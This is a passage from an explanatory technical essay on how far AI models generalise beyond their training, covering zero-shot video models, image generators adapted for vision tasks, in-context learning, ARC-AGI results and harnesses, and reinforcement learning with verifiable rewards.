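The fourth sense of going beyond the training data is doing a kind of work that nobody trained the model to do, whereas lengthening a string or recombining familiar shapes leaves the task the same. A common claim is that a narrow model, such as an image generator, can't do this. In its strongest form, the claim is that the model's training examples, loss, output format and everything else about it serve one job, so developers would have to build a new training pipeline, with new examples, output layers and loss, to make it measure distances or outline tumours.

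Computer vision has usually relied on separate models for separate tasks. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) make this point in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* and add that "training-free transfer to novel tasks is rare". They argue that large video generators are changing this.

A "new training pipeline" can mean very different amounts of work:

1. New prompt: the user gives the model a different instruction, and its weights stay the same.
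2. Light fine-tuning: developers train the model a little more on examples of the new task but keep its architecture and loss.
3. Modified model: developers add or change parts of the model and then retrain it.
4. New model: developers start again from random weights.

An image generator can already do some other tasks when the user changes only the prompt. But prompting alone often gives unreliable results, and the generators that compete with specialist models have all had some training on the new task.

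### Changing only the prompt

Wiedemer and colleagues tested Veo 3, a Google model that generates video. They gave it a picture as the first frame and a written instruction, and it generated the rest of an eight-second, 192-frame video. To make it detect edges, for example, they asked for all the edges to turn into black outlines while everything else faded away.

They tried 62 tasks in this way, generated 12 videos for each, and judged the success of each video themselves. Veo 3 removed blur every time. It traced edges in 92% of videos and sharpened a low-resolution picture in 75%, but it outlined separate objects correctly in only 33% and coloured a black-and-white picture correctly in 8%. In editing tasks, it filled in missing parts of a picture every time and removed the background in 83% of videos.

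The model simulated some physical events better than others. When a hand let go of an object in water, the video was right 83% of the time for a rock and 58% for a bottle cap. Falling objects moved correctly in half the videos, whether the prompt set the scene on Earth or on the Moon. Puzzles were mostly harder. A mouse got through a maze to its cheese without crossing any walls in 17% of videos, and numbered bubbles popped in the right order in 8%.

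A rate of 8% is one success in 12 videos, usually all made from the same picture, so these figures are rough. Wiedemer and colleagues treat any rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability and a rate near 100% as a sign that it is reliable.

They tested seven tasks more thoroughly, which brought the total to 18,384 videos. For most of these they report pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts is correct. On mazes laid out on a 5 × 5 grid, Veo 3 reached 78%, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had announced five months earlier. If all the mazes were equally hard, a model that solved them once in seven attempts would do about as well:

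1 − (6/7)¹⁰ ≈ 0.79

Pass@10 is useful when a verifier can pick out the successful attempt. A program can check whether a path crosses a wall, but a user with a blurred photograph and no sharp original can't check which of ten versions is right. Allowing ten attempts also raises the score that guessing would get. In one test, Veo 3 had to line up all the animals in a picture containing between one and nine, and the right number appeared in up to 93% of cases. Random guesses would get the number right within ten attempts 69% of the time, and Veo 2 did about as well as random guessing.

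Specialist models still outperformed Veo 3 in Wiedemer and colleagues' comparisons. On edge detection, Veo 3 scored 0.77 with ten attempts, while the best specialist scored 0.90. On visual analogies, Veo 3 could apply a change of colour or size to a new object, but it did worse than chance on reflections and rotations, which suggests that it systematically applied the wrong change.

The wording of the prompt had a large effect. When the model had to complete a symmetrical pattern, the best and worst prompts differed by 40 percentage points for recognisable shapes and by 64 for random patterns. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore treat their results as a lower bound on what Veo 3 can do. That is a reasonable claim about the model's abilities, but users benefit from those abilities only once they find the right prompt.

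### Where the answers come from

A language model may be responsible for some of these successes. The public version of Veo uses one to rewrite each prompt before passing it to the video generator. Wiedemer and colleagues think this language model probably solved the small Sudoku puzzles, which were correct in 67% of videos. To check other tasks, they gave the pictures to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model that accepts images. Gemini could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or a task in which a robot had to drive to a blue area, so the video generator probably solved those itself. The researchers did not run this check on every task.

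It is also hard to know how new the tasks were. According to Wiedemer and colleagues, developers explicitly train video models for only one of the perceptual tasks, removing noise. But Veo 3 was trained on an enormous amount of video, which may include demonstrations of edge detection or maze solving. It outlined objects better when the prompt asked for a green background instead of a white one, and the researchers suggest that this may be because green screens are so common. If so, the model was partly relying on a pattern that was common in its training data.

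### A harsher test of video models

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* that video models are not ready to reason on their own. Their benchmark, MME-CoF, has 59 prompts in 12 categories, including geometry, physics, counting, reading charts, clicking on computer screens and examining medical images. Six video models each made six videos per prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every video from 0 to 4 on five criteria.

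Every model averaged below 2. OpenAI's Sora 2 came first with 1.72, the main version of Veo 3 scored 1.45, and an early version of the Chinese model Kling came last with 0.64. The videos scored best on visual stability and worst on following the instructions, where no model averaged above 0.59.

Guo and colleagues also examined Veo 3's mistakes. When asked to rotate a flat picture, it often rotated the scene in three dimensions. When zooming in on charts, it added to them or distorted them, and it kept drawing after a geometric construction was complete. In one kitchen scene, it created a new cucumber instead of moving the existing one as instructed. It could follow short paths with few branches, but not reliably, and it almost always failed on long paths with many branches. The researchers argue that it favors plausible pictures over correct ones, as one would expect from training on ordinary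 video.

The benchmark has only about five prompts per category, and scores vary widely from one video to another. None of the five criteria directly measures whether the answer is right, so camera shake can lower the score of a video that solves the problem. A score of 1.72 out of 4 therefore does not mean that Sora 2 solved 43% of the problems.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they asked different questions. Wiedemer and colleagues mainly asked whether Veo 3 could ever do a task, while Guo and colleagues asked whether it could do so reliably. A model that solves a maze once in seven attempts can do the task, but not reliably. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and the improvement from Veo 2 to Veo 3 shows how quickly such results can go out of date.

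### Using a generator to classify pictures

An image generator can also do a new task without generating a picture. In 2023 Kevin Clark and Priyank Jaini, among others, used text-to-image diffusion models as classifiers. Their method relies on the model's ability to predict the noise in a picture with the help of a caption. The prediction should be better when the caption fits the picture.

Suppose a program has to decide whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. It adds known noise ε to the photograph to get a noisy version y. It then runs the network once with the caption "a photo of a cat" and once with "a photo of a dog", and compares the errors:

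error(caption) = average of ‖ε − predicted noise(y, caption)‖²

The program repeats this with different noise and chooses the caption with the smaller average error. The network's weights stay the same, and it performs the same task as in training. The only new part is the short program that uses its errors to choose between captions.

This is slow because the network has to run separately for every label on each noisy copy of the photograph. With 1,000 labels and 100 copies, that would mean 100,000 runs. The method can also choose only from labels that somebody has supplied.

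### Light fine-tuning

Veo 3's depth maps and outlines can look right without being usable as measurements. If a model paints near objects in warm colours and distant ones in cool colours, a person can tell which is closer, but a program can't convert the colours into metres unless it knows exactly which colour stands for which distance. In April 2026, Gabeur, Long and colleagues published *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, in which they taught Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, to use exact colour codes like this. They called the resulting model Vision Banana.

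They mixed a small proportion of computer vision examples into the generator's original training data and continued training. They did not change the architecture or add a special loss. Every answer is an ordinary picture, so one set of weights handles all the tasks, and the prompt determines which task the model does.

An image generator can label the parts of a scene if the prompt gives each category a colour, such as red for cats and yellow for the background. The model paints the scene in those colours, and a program assigns each pixel to the category with the nearest colour. Measured in amounts of red, green and blue, pure red is (255, 0, 0) and yellow is (255, 255, 0). A slightly inaccurate pixel of (250, 12, 8) is about 15 units from red and 243 from yellow, so the program still labels it as part of a cat.

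This doesn't work when the task is to separate five dogs from one another, because nobody knows beforehand how many colours the answer needs. Instead, the prompt names only the kind of object and the background colour, and the model gives each dog its own colour. Afterwards, a program groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour and discards specks and thin borders. It also joins separate patches of the same colour if they are close enough to be parts of one dog standing behind a post.

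Distances need a more careful code, since they have no upper limit and colours do. With the settings that Gabeur and colleagues chose, their formula turns a distance of d metres into a number between 0 and 1:

f = 1 − 1/(1 + d/10)²

An object 1 metre away gets 0.17, one at 10 metres gets 0.75, and one at 90 metres gets 0.99. The next step turns f into a colour. If the amounts of red, green and blue are the three dimensions of a cube, black is at one corner and white is at the opposite one. The code follows a fixed path along the cube's edges from black to white, and f determines how far along the path to go. To decode a pixel, a program finds the nearest point on the path, reads off f and reverses the formula:

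d = 10 · (1/√(1 − f) − 1)

Three quarters of the path covers the first 10 metres, because robotics and similar applications need accuracy at close range. This makes depth less accurate for distant objects. If f is wrong by 0.01, an object 10 metres away may appear to be at 10.4 metres, but one 90 metres away may appear to be at 61.

### Vision Banana against the specialists

The table compares Vision Banana with other models on four tests of outlining objects, where higher scores are better. SAM 3 is Meta's specialist model for this work. The middle column gives the best result from a competitor not trained on the benchmark's own examples, and the last column gives the best result that Gabeur and colleagues list for a model that was trained on them.

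| Test | Vision Banana | Best competitor not trained on the benchmark | Best model trained on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling street scenes (Cityscapes) | 69.9 | 65.2 (SAM 3) | 84.2 |
| Finding a described object (RefCOCOg) | 73.8 | 73.4 (SAM 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 83.8 |
| Finding an object by reasoning (ReasonSeg) | 79.3, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.0 (SAM 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 65.0 |
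| Outlining every instance (SA-Co/Gold) | 47.5, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.6 (OWLv2) | 61.2 (SAM 3 with Llama 3.2) |

The Cityscapes score measures how much the predicted and correct regions overlap, averaged over 19 categories such as road, person and sky. Vision Banana beat SAM 3 by 4.7 points but scored more than 14 points below a specialist model trained on Cityscapes.

Gabeur and colleagues call their results "zero-shot transfer", meaning that Vision Banana did not train on the examples supplied with each benchmark. It did train on outlining objects and estimating distances, so the results show that an image generator can learn such tasks from relatively few examples. They do not show that it can do a task with no training aimed at it, which is the stricter meaning of "zero-shot". Some ability did transfer between tasks, because the model was taught to follow free-form descriptions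 only when finding a described object, but could also follow them when outlining several, such as only the crescent-shaped croissants.

Two of the four scores depended on a language model. In ReasonSeg, Gemini 2.5 Pro first turned a question that required reasoning into a plain description of the object. SAM 3 had the same help, so that comparison is fair. In SA-Co/Gold, most of the questions ask about objects that are not in the picture, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite decided which questions Vision Banana should attempt at all. The score on this test is roughly

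100 × (quality of the outlines) × (accuracy about whether the object is present)

The two values were 0.56 and 0.84 for Vision Banana, and 0.55 and 0.38 for DINO-X, a competitor with no such helper. DINO-X scored 21.3, but would have scored about 46 if it had matched Vision Banana's accuracy in judging which objects were present. Nearly all of Vision Banana's lead over DINO-X therefore came from Gemini, and Gabeur and colleagues acknowledge that earlier models would benefit from a similar helper.

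Vision Banana estimated distances in photographs without a helper. Across four collections, an average of 92.9% of its estimates were within about 25% of the true distance, the usual standard, compared with 91.8% for the specialist Depth Anything 3, which did better on two of the four. On another collection, of driving scenes, Vision Banana scored 64.3%, compared with 84.0% for a different specialist. Its training examples for this task all came from computer graphics, so it had never received a correct distance for a real photograph.

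Learning the new tasks did not noticeably damage the model's ability to generate images. When people compared pictures by Vision Banana and Nano Banana Pro, they preferred Vision Banana's 53.5% of the time for pictures made from text and 47.8% of the time for edited pictures. Both figures are close to the 50% expected if the models were equally good. Mixing in the original training data probably helped, since generators fine-tuned only on vision tasks in earlier projects lost some of their other abilities.

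Gabeur and colleagues take these results as strong evidence that Nano Banana Pro could already represent what was in a picture and only had to learn how to output that information. They do not report how many vision examples they used, and they did not train a similar network without the image generation stage for comparison. Other Google models produced the outlines in the training examples, so Vision Banana may have acquired some of its skill from those models.

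Nano Banana Pro may already be a broad model. According to Wiedemer and colleagues, the official name of the earlier Nano Banana was gemini-2.5-flash-image-preview, which places it in the same family as Google's language models. If Nano Banana Pro was also built on a network trained jointly on text and images, Vision Banana shows that a broad model can learn vision tasks with little extra training, but it is weaker evidence that a generator trained only to make pictures could do the same.

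### Changing the model

Developers were converting image generators to other uses before these models appeared. In a well-known early example, Bingxin Ke and colleagues made Marigold by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on computer-generated scenes to estimate distances. Gabeur and colleagues note that such converted models could match the best specialist models on their chosen task but lost their generality.

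In *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners* (July 2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues converted WAN 2.1, a text-to-video model whose weights anyone can download, into GenCeption, a model that does several tasks. WAN 2.1 is a better test of the narrow-model claim than Nano Banana Pro because it makes only videos, though it depends on a separate network trained to process the prompt's text.

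WAN 2.1 normally begins with noise and needs 50 passes through the network to produce a video. GenCeption takes an existing video, tells the network that no noise is left in it, and uses the output of a single pass. In its original training, the network learned to predict the difference v between the noise ε and the clean video x₀. The developers reverse the sign:

−v = x₀ − ε

The output then starts closer to a clean video, which makes it easier to fine-tune the network to produce a video of distances, outlines or surface directions instead. This changes how the network runs but keeps almost all of its structure. To make the network output the positions of a person's joints, which are lists of coordinates, the developers had to add new inputs and a small output network.

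Most of the fine-tuning data came from 7,500 artificial videos. The developers made these by animating 800 digital people with 200 recorded movements, so a graphics program could supply the exact distance of every pixel. They added three other artificial collections for estimating distances. The table gives the average error on three standard tests, as a percentage of the true distance. GenCeption estimates distances relative to the typical distance in a scene, not in metres as Vision Banana does.

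| Model | Parameters | Video frames used to learn the task | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenCeption | 14 billion | 1.23 million | 7.1% |
| VGGT-Ω | 1 billion | about 600 million | 6.7% |
| D4RT | 1 billion | about 86 million | 8.2% |
| Depth Anything 3 | 1.15 billion | about 200 million | 9.6% |

GenCeption used about 70 times fewer frames than D4RT and 490 times fewer than VGGT-Ω. The paper's summary gives a range of 7 to 500 times. These savings apply only to the last stage of training and exclude the videos used to pretrain WAN 2.1. A developer who can download WAN 2.1 needs far less new data because someone else has already paid for that pretraining. GenCeption is also more than ten times as large as the specialist models.

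Wang and colleagues trained the same network on the same data starting from random weights, a comparison that was missing for Vision Banana, and it barely improved. The network learned better the more layers they copied from the video generator WAN 2.1, so the knowledge that made the new task easy came from learning to generate video.

Other kinds of pretraining helped less. After fine-tuning on the same 7,500 videos, a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained to fill in hidden parts of videos had an average error of 15.4%, compared with 12.2% for the smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter version of WAN 2.1. Wang and colleagues suggest that generating video is the better training task. But the models had also learned from different videos, so the task may not be the only cause of the difference.

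GenCeption was less impressive on some tasks. One test of its ability to find a described object used the MeViS dataset, which the paper also lists among the model's training data. The paper says elsewhere that the model did not train on any benchmark's own training set, so it is unclear how independent that test was. On Ref-DAVIS, which is not on that list, the version trained on all the picture-like tasks scored 75.8, close to an earlier specialist model's 75.1.

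GenCeption also worked on animals and robots, although its artificial training videos showed only people, one at a time. It produced detailed results for real videos of several people and picked out a cat's whiskers. Wang and colleagues show examples but give no success rates. WAN 2.1 had presumably already learned from many videos of animals, so the new part was combining a familiar subject with a recently learned task, as when a generator that has drawn triangles and green shapes has to draw a green triangle.

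### Sound and movement

An image generator can produce things other than pictures if developers can represent them as pictures. In 2022 Seth Forsgren and Hayk Martiros fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on spectrograms, which are pictures of sound with time along one axis and pitch along the other. Their system, Riffusion, draws a spectrogram from a description of the music, and a separate program converts it to audio. The architecture did not change, so this was light fine-tuning, even though the final product is music.

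Controlling a robot usually takes more than a new prompt because its motors require numerical commands. Veo 3 generated convincing videos of robot hands opening a jar, but Wiedemer and colleagues did not connect it to a robot. In *Cosmos Policy* (2026), researchers at NVIDIA and elsewhere fine-tuned a video generator on recordings of robots at work. They placed the robot's commands among the compressed video frames, so the model generated them the same way it generated video. The model needed no new architecture, but it still had to learn from demonstrations on the kind of robot it would control.

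### What pictures leave out

In nearly all of these cases, the answer is a picture, a video or something that a simple program can recover from one. Tasks that don't fit this format have been harder to add. When Wang and colleagues trained GenCeption on joint coordinates alongside the picture-like tasks, its accuracy on the coordinates fell severely, and it also did worse on some of the other tasks. They suspect that the added parts disrupted what the network had learned from video. They recommend turning the answer into a picture where possible. They did this for the camera's position and direction, which need six numbers per pixel, but a picture has only three. They put three of the numbers in the middle of the frame and the other three around the edge.

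In principle, a model could draw anything as pixels, including an essay or a computer program. But drawing legible letters is much easier than writing a program that runs correctly, and learning to predict ordinary video gives a network little practice at writing one. None of these generators held a conversation or wrote working code. When a test involved difficult language, Gabeur and colleagues gave that part to Gemini.

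Video models also can't carry out long plans yet. Wiedemer and colleagues compare a video's frames to the written steps in chain-of-thought reasoning, since each frame can bring a maze a little closer to its solution. But an eight-second clip can show only a short plan. The comparison is also loose for models such as WAN 2.1, which refine all the frames of a clip together. They work out the beginning and end of the route at the same time, while a language model can finish one step and then use it to work out the next.

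## Can a model pick up a new task without retraining?

In the zero-shot tests of Veo 3, the prompt contained an instruction and a starting picture. In-context learning adds worked examples to the prompt, and language models can often infer the task from a few of them, with no change to their weights. But a model may only be recognising a task from its training data rather than learning a new one. Researchers can tell which is happening in small experiments, because they choose every task the model trains on.

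### Learning a function from the prompt

Suppose a hidden rule turns two numbers into one by multiplying each by a fixed weight and adding the results:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The prompt shows that (1, 1) gives 1 and (1, −1) gives 5, and the model must find the result for (2, 1). Adding the equations w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ − w₂ = 5 gives 2w₁ = 6, so w₁ is 3, w₂ is −2 and the answer is 4. If the examples contain random errors, the standard method is least squares, which picks the weights that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

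Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained transformers from scratch on prompts containing example inputs and outputs of a function, followed by a new input. The transformers predicted the new output for linear functions they had never seen, about as accurately as least squares. Others, trained on more complicated functions such as decision trees and small neural networks, matched or beat learning algorithms designed for those functions. The weights stayed the same from one function to the next, so the networks had learned a way to fit functions, not just particular functions.

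Whether a network learns such a method depends on how many different functions it trains on. Suppose the training prompts came from only two rules, y = x and y = 5x, with random errors of variance 1. A new prompt comes from y = 2x and shows that 1 gives 2 and 2 gives 4. A learner that is perfectly adapted to its training data considers only the two rules it knows. Their squared errors on the new examples add up to 5 and 45, so the odds in favour of y = x are

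e^((45 − 5)/2) = e²⁰ ≈ 485 million to 1

It therefore predicts an output of 3 for an input of 3, whereas least squares correctly predicts 6. A perfect diffusion model likewise treats its training pictures as the only possible ones, so it copies them.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós and colleagues (2023) varied the number of training functions but kept the total number of training sequences at 128 million. With up to about 64 functions, their transformer nearly matched the best strategy for its training tasks and could not solve new ones. With many more functions, it could solve new tasks, but only by departing from that strategy. In small transformers the change came at about 2,900 functions, and training four times as long made little difference. As with the pairings of shapes and colours, adding variety helped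 more than extra practice on the same examples.

A network that has learned a general method may still be able to use it only on the kinds of function it trained on. *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky et al., 2023) reports that transformers trained on several families of functions could pick the right family for a prompt, but did badly on functions outside those families.

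These early experiments used artificial functions. In their 2026 work on ABA and ABB patterns, Li and Webb also found that diverse training data led networks to learn an abstract rule. Large language models train on far more varied material, so they should cover many more kinds of task, but nobody can list them. To test whether the models can learn something new, researchers need tasks that are unlikely to be in the training data.

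### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

In 2019, François Chollet designed a test of how well a system learns new tasks. He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can raise it as far as they like with training data or handwritten rules. A chess program may beat every human player yet be unable to learn draughts. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed. By this definition, someone who learns a game in ten minutes shows more intelligence than someone who takes ten weeks to reach the same level, provided they started with the same knowledge.

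His test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In one public puzzle, the first grid is 3 × 3, with some cells coloured, and the second is 9 × 9, made up of nine 3 × 3 blocks. Each block is a copy of the first grid if the cell in the corresponding position of the first grid is coloured, and blank if it isn't.

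ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025 and uses the same format, but its puzzles require more steps. For example, the solver might have to work out from a key that the number of holes in a shape determines its colour, then recolour the other shapes to match. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first version and 300 seconds for one from the second, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests.

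The third version, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games on a 64 × 64 grid. Players are told which controls are available but not what the controls do or how to win. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A player has to discover how to move, what happens when it meets a guard and how the patrols behave, then use this to get through nine levels.

### Training on the puzzle itself

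Test-time training, unlike in-context learning, temporarily changes the model's weights, using the new task's own examples. Suppose an ARC puzzle comes with three solved pairs. A program can hide the answer to each pair in turn and treat the other two as examples, which gives three practice problems with known answers. Rotating or mirroring all the grids in a problem in the same way gives eight versions of it, or 24 problems in all, and swapping colours gives many more. The program briefly fine-tunes the model on these, has it solve the real problem, and restores the original weights before the next puzzle.

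Test-time training counts as retraining in a narrow sense, but nobody has to collect data for the new task. It was the breakthrough of ARC Prize's 2024 competition, where the score on private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles reached 53.5%. The winners in 2020 had scored about 20% with a program that tried combinations of handwritten operations. In 2025, a team from NVIDIA combined test-time training with a large supply of artificial puzzles and won with 24% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize puts the cost at $0.20 per puzzle.

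The CompressARC system uses no pretraining. It starts a new network for each puzzle and trains it only on that puzzle, looking for the shortest description of the grids. ARC Prize reports scores of about 20 to 34% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Because the network is trained on no other puzzles, its successes must come from the puzzle's own examples and the network's inductive bias. The 4% score suggests that these are rarely enough for harder puzzles.

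Developers of large language models made progress another way, by having the models reason at length before answering. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper credits OpenAI's o1 and o3 with the first signs of this progress on ARC-AGI-1, and says that language models without such reasoning still did poorly on that benchmark in March 2026.

### How quickly the scores rose

On ARC-AGI-2, the best score by a language model rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 that July and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

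Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. When the test launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists the next records as 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard version and 99.9% on a version that let it use OpenAI's memory features.

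These percentages do not show how many games a model won. If a typical person needs h actions to complete a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

(h/a)²

up to a limit slightly above 100%. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a model that completes only the first three levels can score at most 6/15, or 40%. A very low score can therefore come from failing to finish levels or from finishing them slowly. Thinking does not count as an action, however long it takes.

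The claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people beat each game, usually out of about ten who tried. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games. All ten players beat one game, but only 2 of 14 beat another. Altogether, 145 of the 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average tester scored 48% on these games. The average person would probably score lower on the private games, which are harder, so Astra's 62.7% on them may already be above the human average.

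### What the model remembers between moves

Astra's two scores differ because of the harness, the software that runs the model and manages its memory. In July, OpenAI examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly on the official harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its moves and brief notes. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A game frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, at most 42 frames would fit. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each turn and gradually lost the record of what it had tried.

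OpenAI ran the model with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. Neither setting contains information about the games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet considered such settings fair if they were not developed for the test and every customer can use them. He ruled out harnesses that were built to solve the test or that contain knowledge of its format.

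ARC Prize now reports results from two kinds of harness. The standard one gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other uses the developer's own memory features. With those features, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference to Astra's score, which was 96.7% even with the reasoning setting at "none". On the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on the reasoning setting.

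The 99.9% is a real result, but it comes from a different test than GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. The comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%, still eight times Sol's score.

A harness can also supply the strategy. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes one that has the model write a program simulating the game, compare the program's predictions with what happens, and search for good moves in the simulation once it is reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games this way, up from 13.3%. Another agent with a harness, in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), cleared 143 of the 183 public levels. On those levels, it typically used about three quarters as many actions as the human baseline.

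It is hard to know how much of such results to credit to the model. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built a harness with a few of the public games in mind. Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without the harness and 97.1% with it, but on another game it scored 0% either way. ARC Prize also wrote a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves. The organization refuses to list scores from the public games on its official leaderboard.

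### Were the games really unfamiliar?

The rising scores could mean that models can now adapt to unfamiliar tasks, or that developers have trained them on so many similar tasks that little is unfamiliar any more. ARC Prize has provided good evidence for the second explanation for the first two versions of the test. During a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model received the grids as numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor which colour each number stood for. The model still wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which is the code ARC uses.

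The *ARC-AGI-3* paper explains how training could make a model familiar with a test's puzzles even when they are kept secret. A developer asks a model to invent puzzles and solve them, has a program check the solutions, and trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of repetitions, the model has trained on so many kinds of puzzles that a secret one is likely to resemble something it has seen. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether or not anyone intended it. A score of over 90% on those tests is therefore weak evidence that a model can adapt to something new.

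The foundation designed the third version to prevent this. The 110 private games use mostly different mechanics from the 25 public ones. Designers also had to make each game different from earlier ones. As a rough check, they considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs.

These precautions make it very unlikely that Astra had memorised solutions. With OpenAI's memory features, ARC Prize found, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The median covers only people who completed the level, so the comparison is fairly demanding. ARC Prize also found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even when they won.

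Astra's notes fit this account. It recorded objects, rules and plans in a compact notation it made up as it went. In a separate test where it could write and run code, it built a maze solver for tu93, then added programs to handle combat and patrols and to check its predictions against what happened in the game. That looks like learning the game's rules, although the code tools gave it an advantage that human testers did not have.

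Still, a new game can resemble games in a model's training data. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so the company could have trained it on similar games, though there is no proof that it did. Guanghan Ning, who runs a private test of puzzle games called Witness, found that Opus 5 also improved on Opus 4.8 in that test, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

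Ning says this is what one would expect from training on one genre of game. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the bad result could be an exception, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Settling this would take results from more unusual games, and only a few are public so far.

Heavy computation is a weaker explanation for Astra's success, because spending more did not reliably produce better scores. Astra's most expensive run cost $49,791 and scored 35.2%, while its cheapest cost $17,332 and scored 98.6%. Keeping the model's earlier reasoning affected the score much more than spending did. Astra still cost far more per game than ARC Prize's testers. Its best run on the standard harness cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per attempt plus $5 for each game they completed.

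Chollet's definition is hard to apply because the test counts the actions a model takes inside a game but not the practice it had beforehand. Two models could each beat a level in 50 actions, one after training on a million similar games and the other after training on none. They would get the same score, but by his definition the second would be far more intelligent.

For this reason, *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) proposes looking at more than final scores and action counts. Researchers could change a puzzle in controlled ways to see whether a model still applies the underlying rule, or check whether it revises its ideas when a game contradicts them. Passing such tests would show only that a model can adapt to small, closed worlds. ARC Prize calls Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that it has general intelligence, because the games have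 fixed rules and goals and the real world is more complicated.

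## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or only draw out existing ones?

ARC Prize suspects that models became good at its first puzzles by training on huge numbers of similar ones, with a program checking their solutions. Developers use the same kind of training to make language models better at mathematics and programming. But the model itself writes the solutions it learns from, so researchers disagree about whether this training gives it new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably.

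### Practice with a verifier

In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, and a training algorithm makes the actions that earned a reward more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called a verifier assigns the reward. For example, a language model might write eight solutions to a mathematics problem, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. The verifier gives each solution 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the correct solutions more likely and the others less likely. Someone has to supply the correct answer or, for a programming problem, the tests that the code must pass, but they don't have to write out a solution for the model to copy.

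GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares each solution with the others in its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/σ

Here rᵢ is the reward for solution i, r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training makes solutions with a positive Aᵢ more likely and those with a negative Aᵢ less likely. If only one of the eight solutions is correct, its Aᵢ is about +2.6 and each of the others has an Aᵢ of about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and σ is 0. The algorithm adds a tiny number to σ to avoid dividing by zero, so every Aᵢ is 0 and the rewards don't change the model.

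Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that this makes the hardest problems nearly useless for training. The model can't earn a reward for a solution it never writes. If it solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a group of eight attempts contains a correct solution 7.7% of the time. If it solves the problem in one attempt in 10,000, this falls to 0.08%.

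The model may still learn to solve such a problem indirectly, because practice on easier problems changes the same weights. The argument therefore explains why RLVR might fail to add abilities, but only experiments can show whether it actually fails to.

### What the base model could already do

To find out whether a model could solve a problem before training, researchers let the base model try it many times and measure pass@k, as in the tests of Veo 3. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent,

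pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

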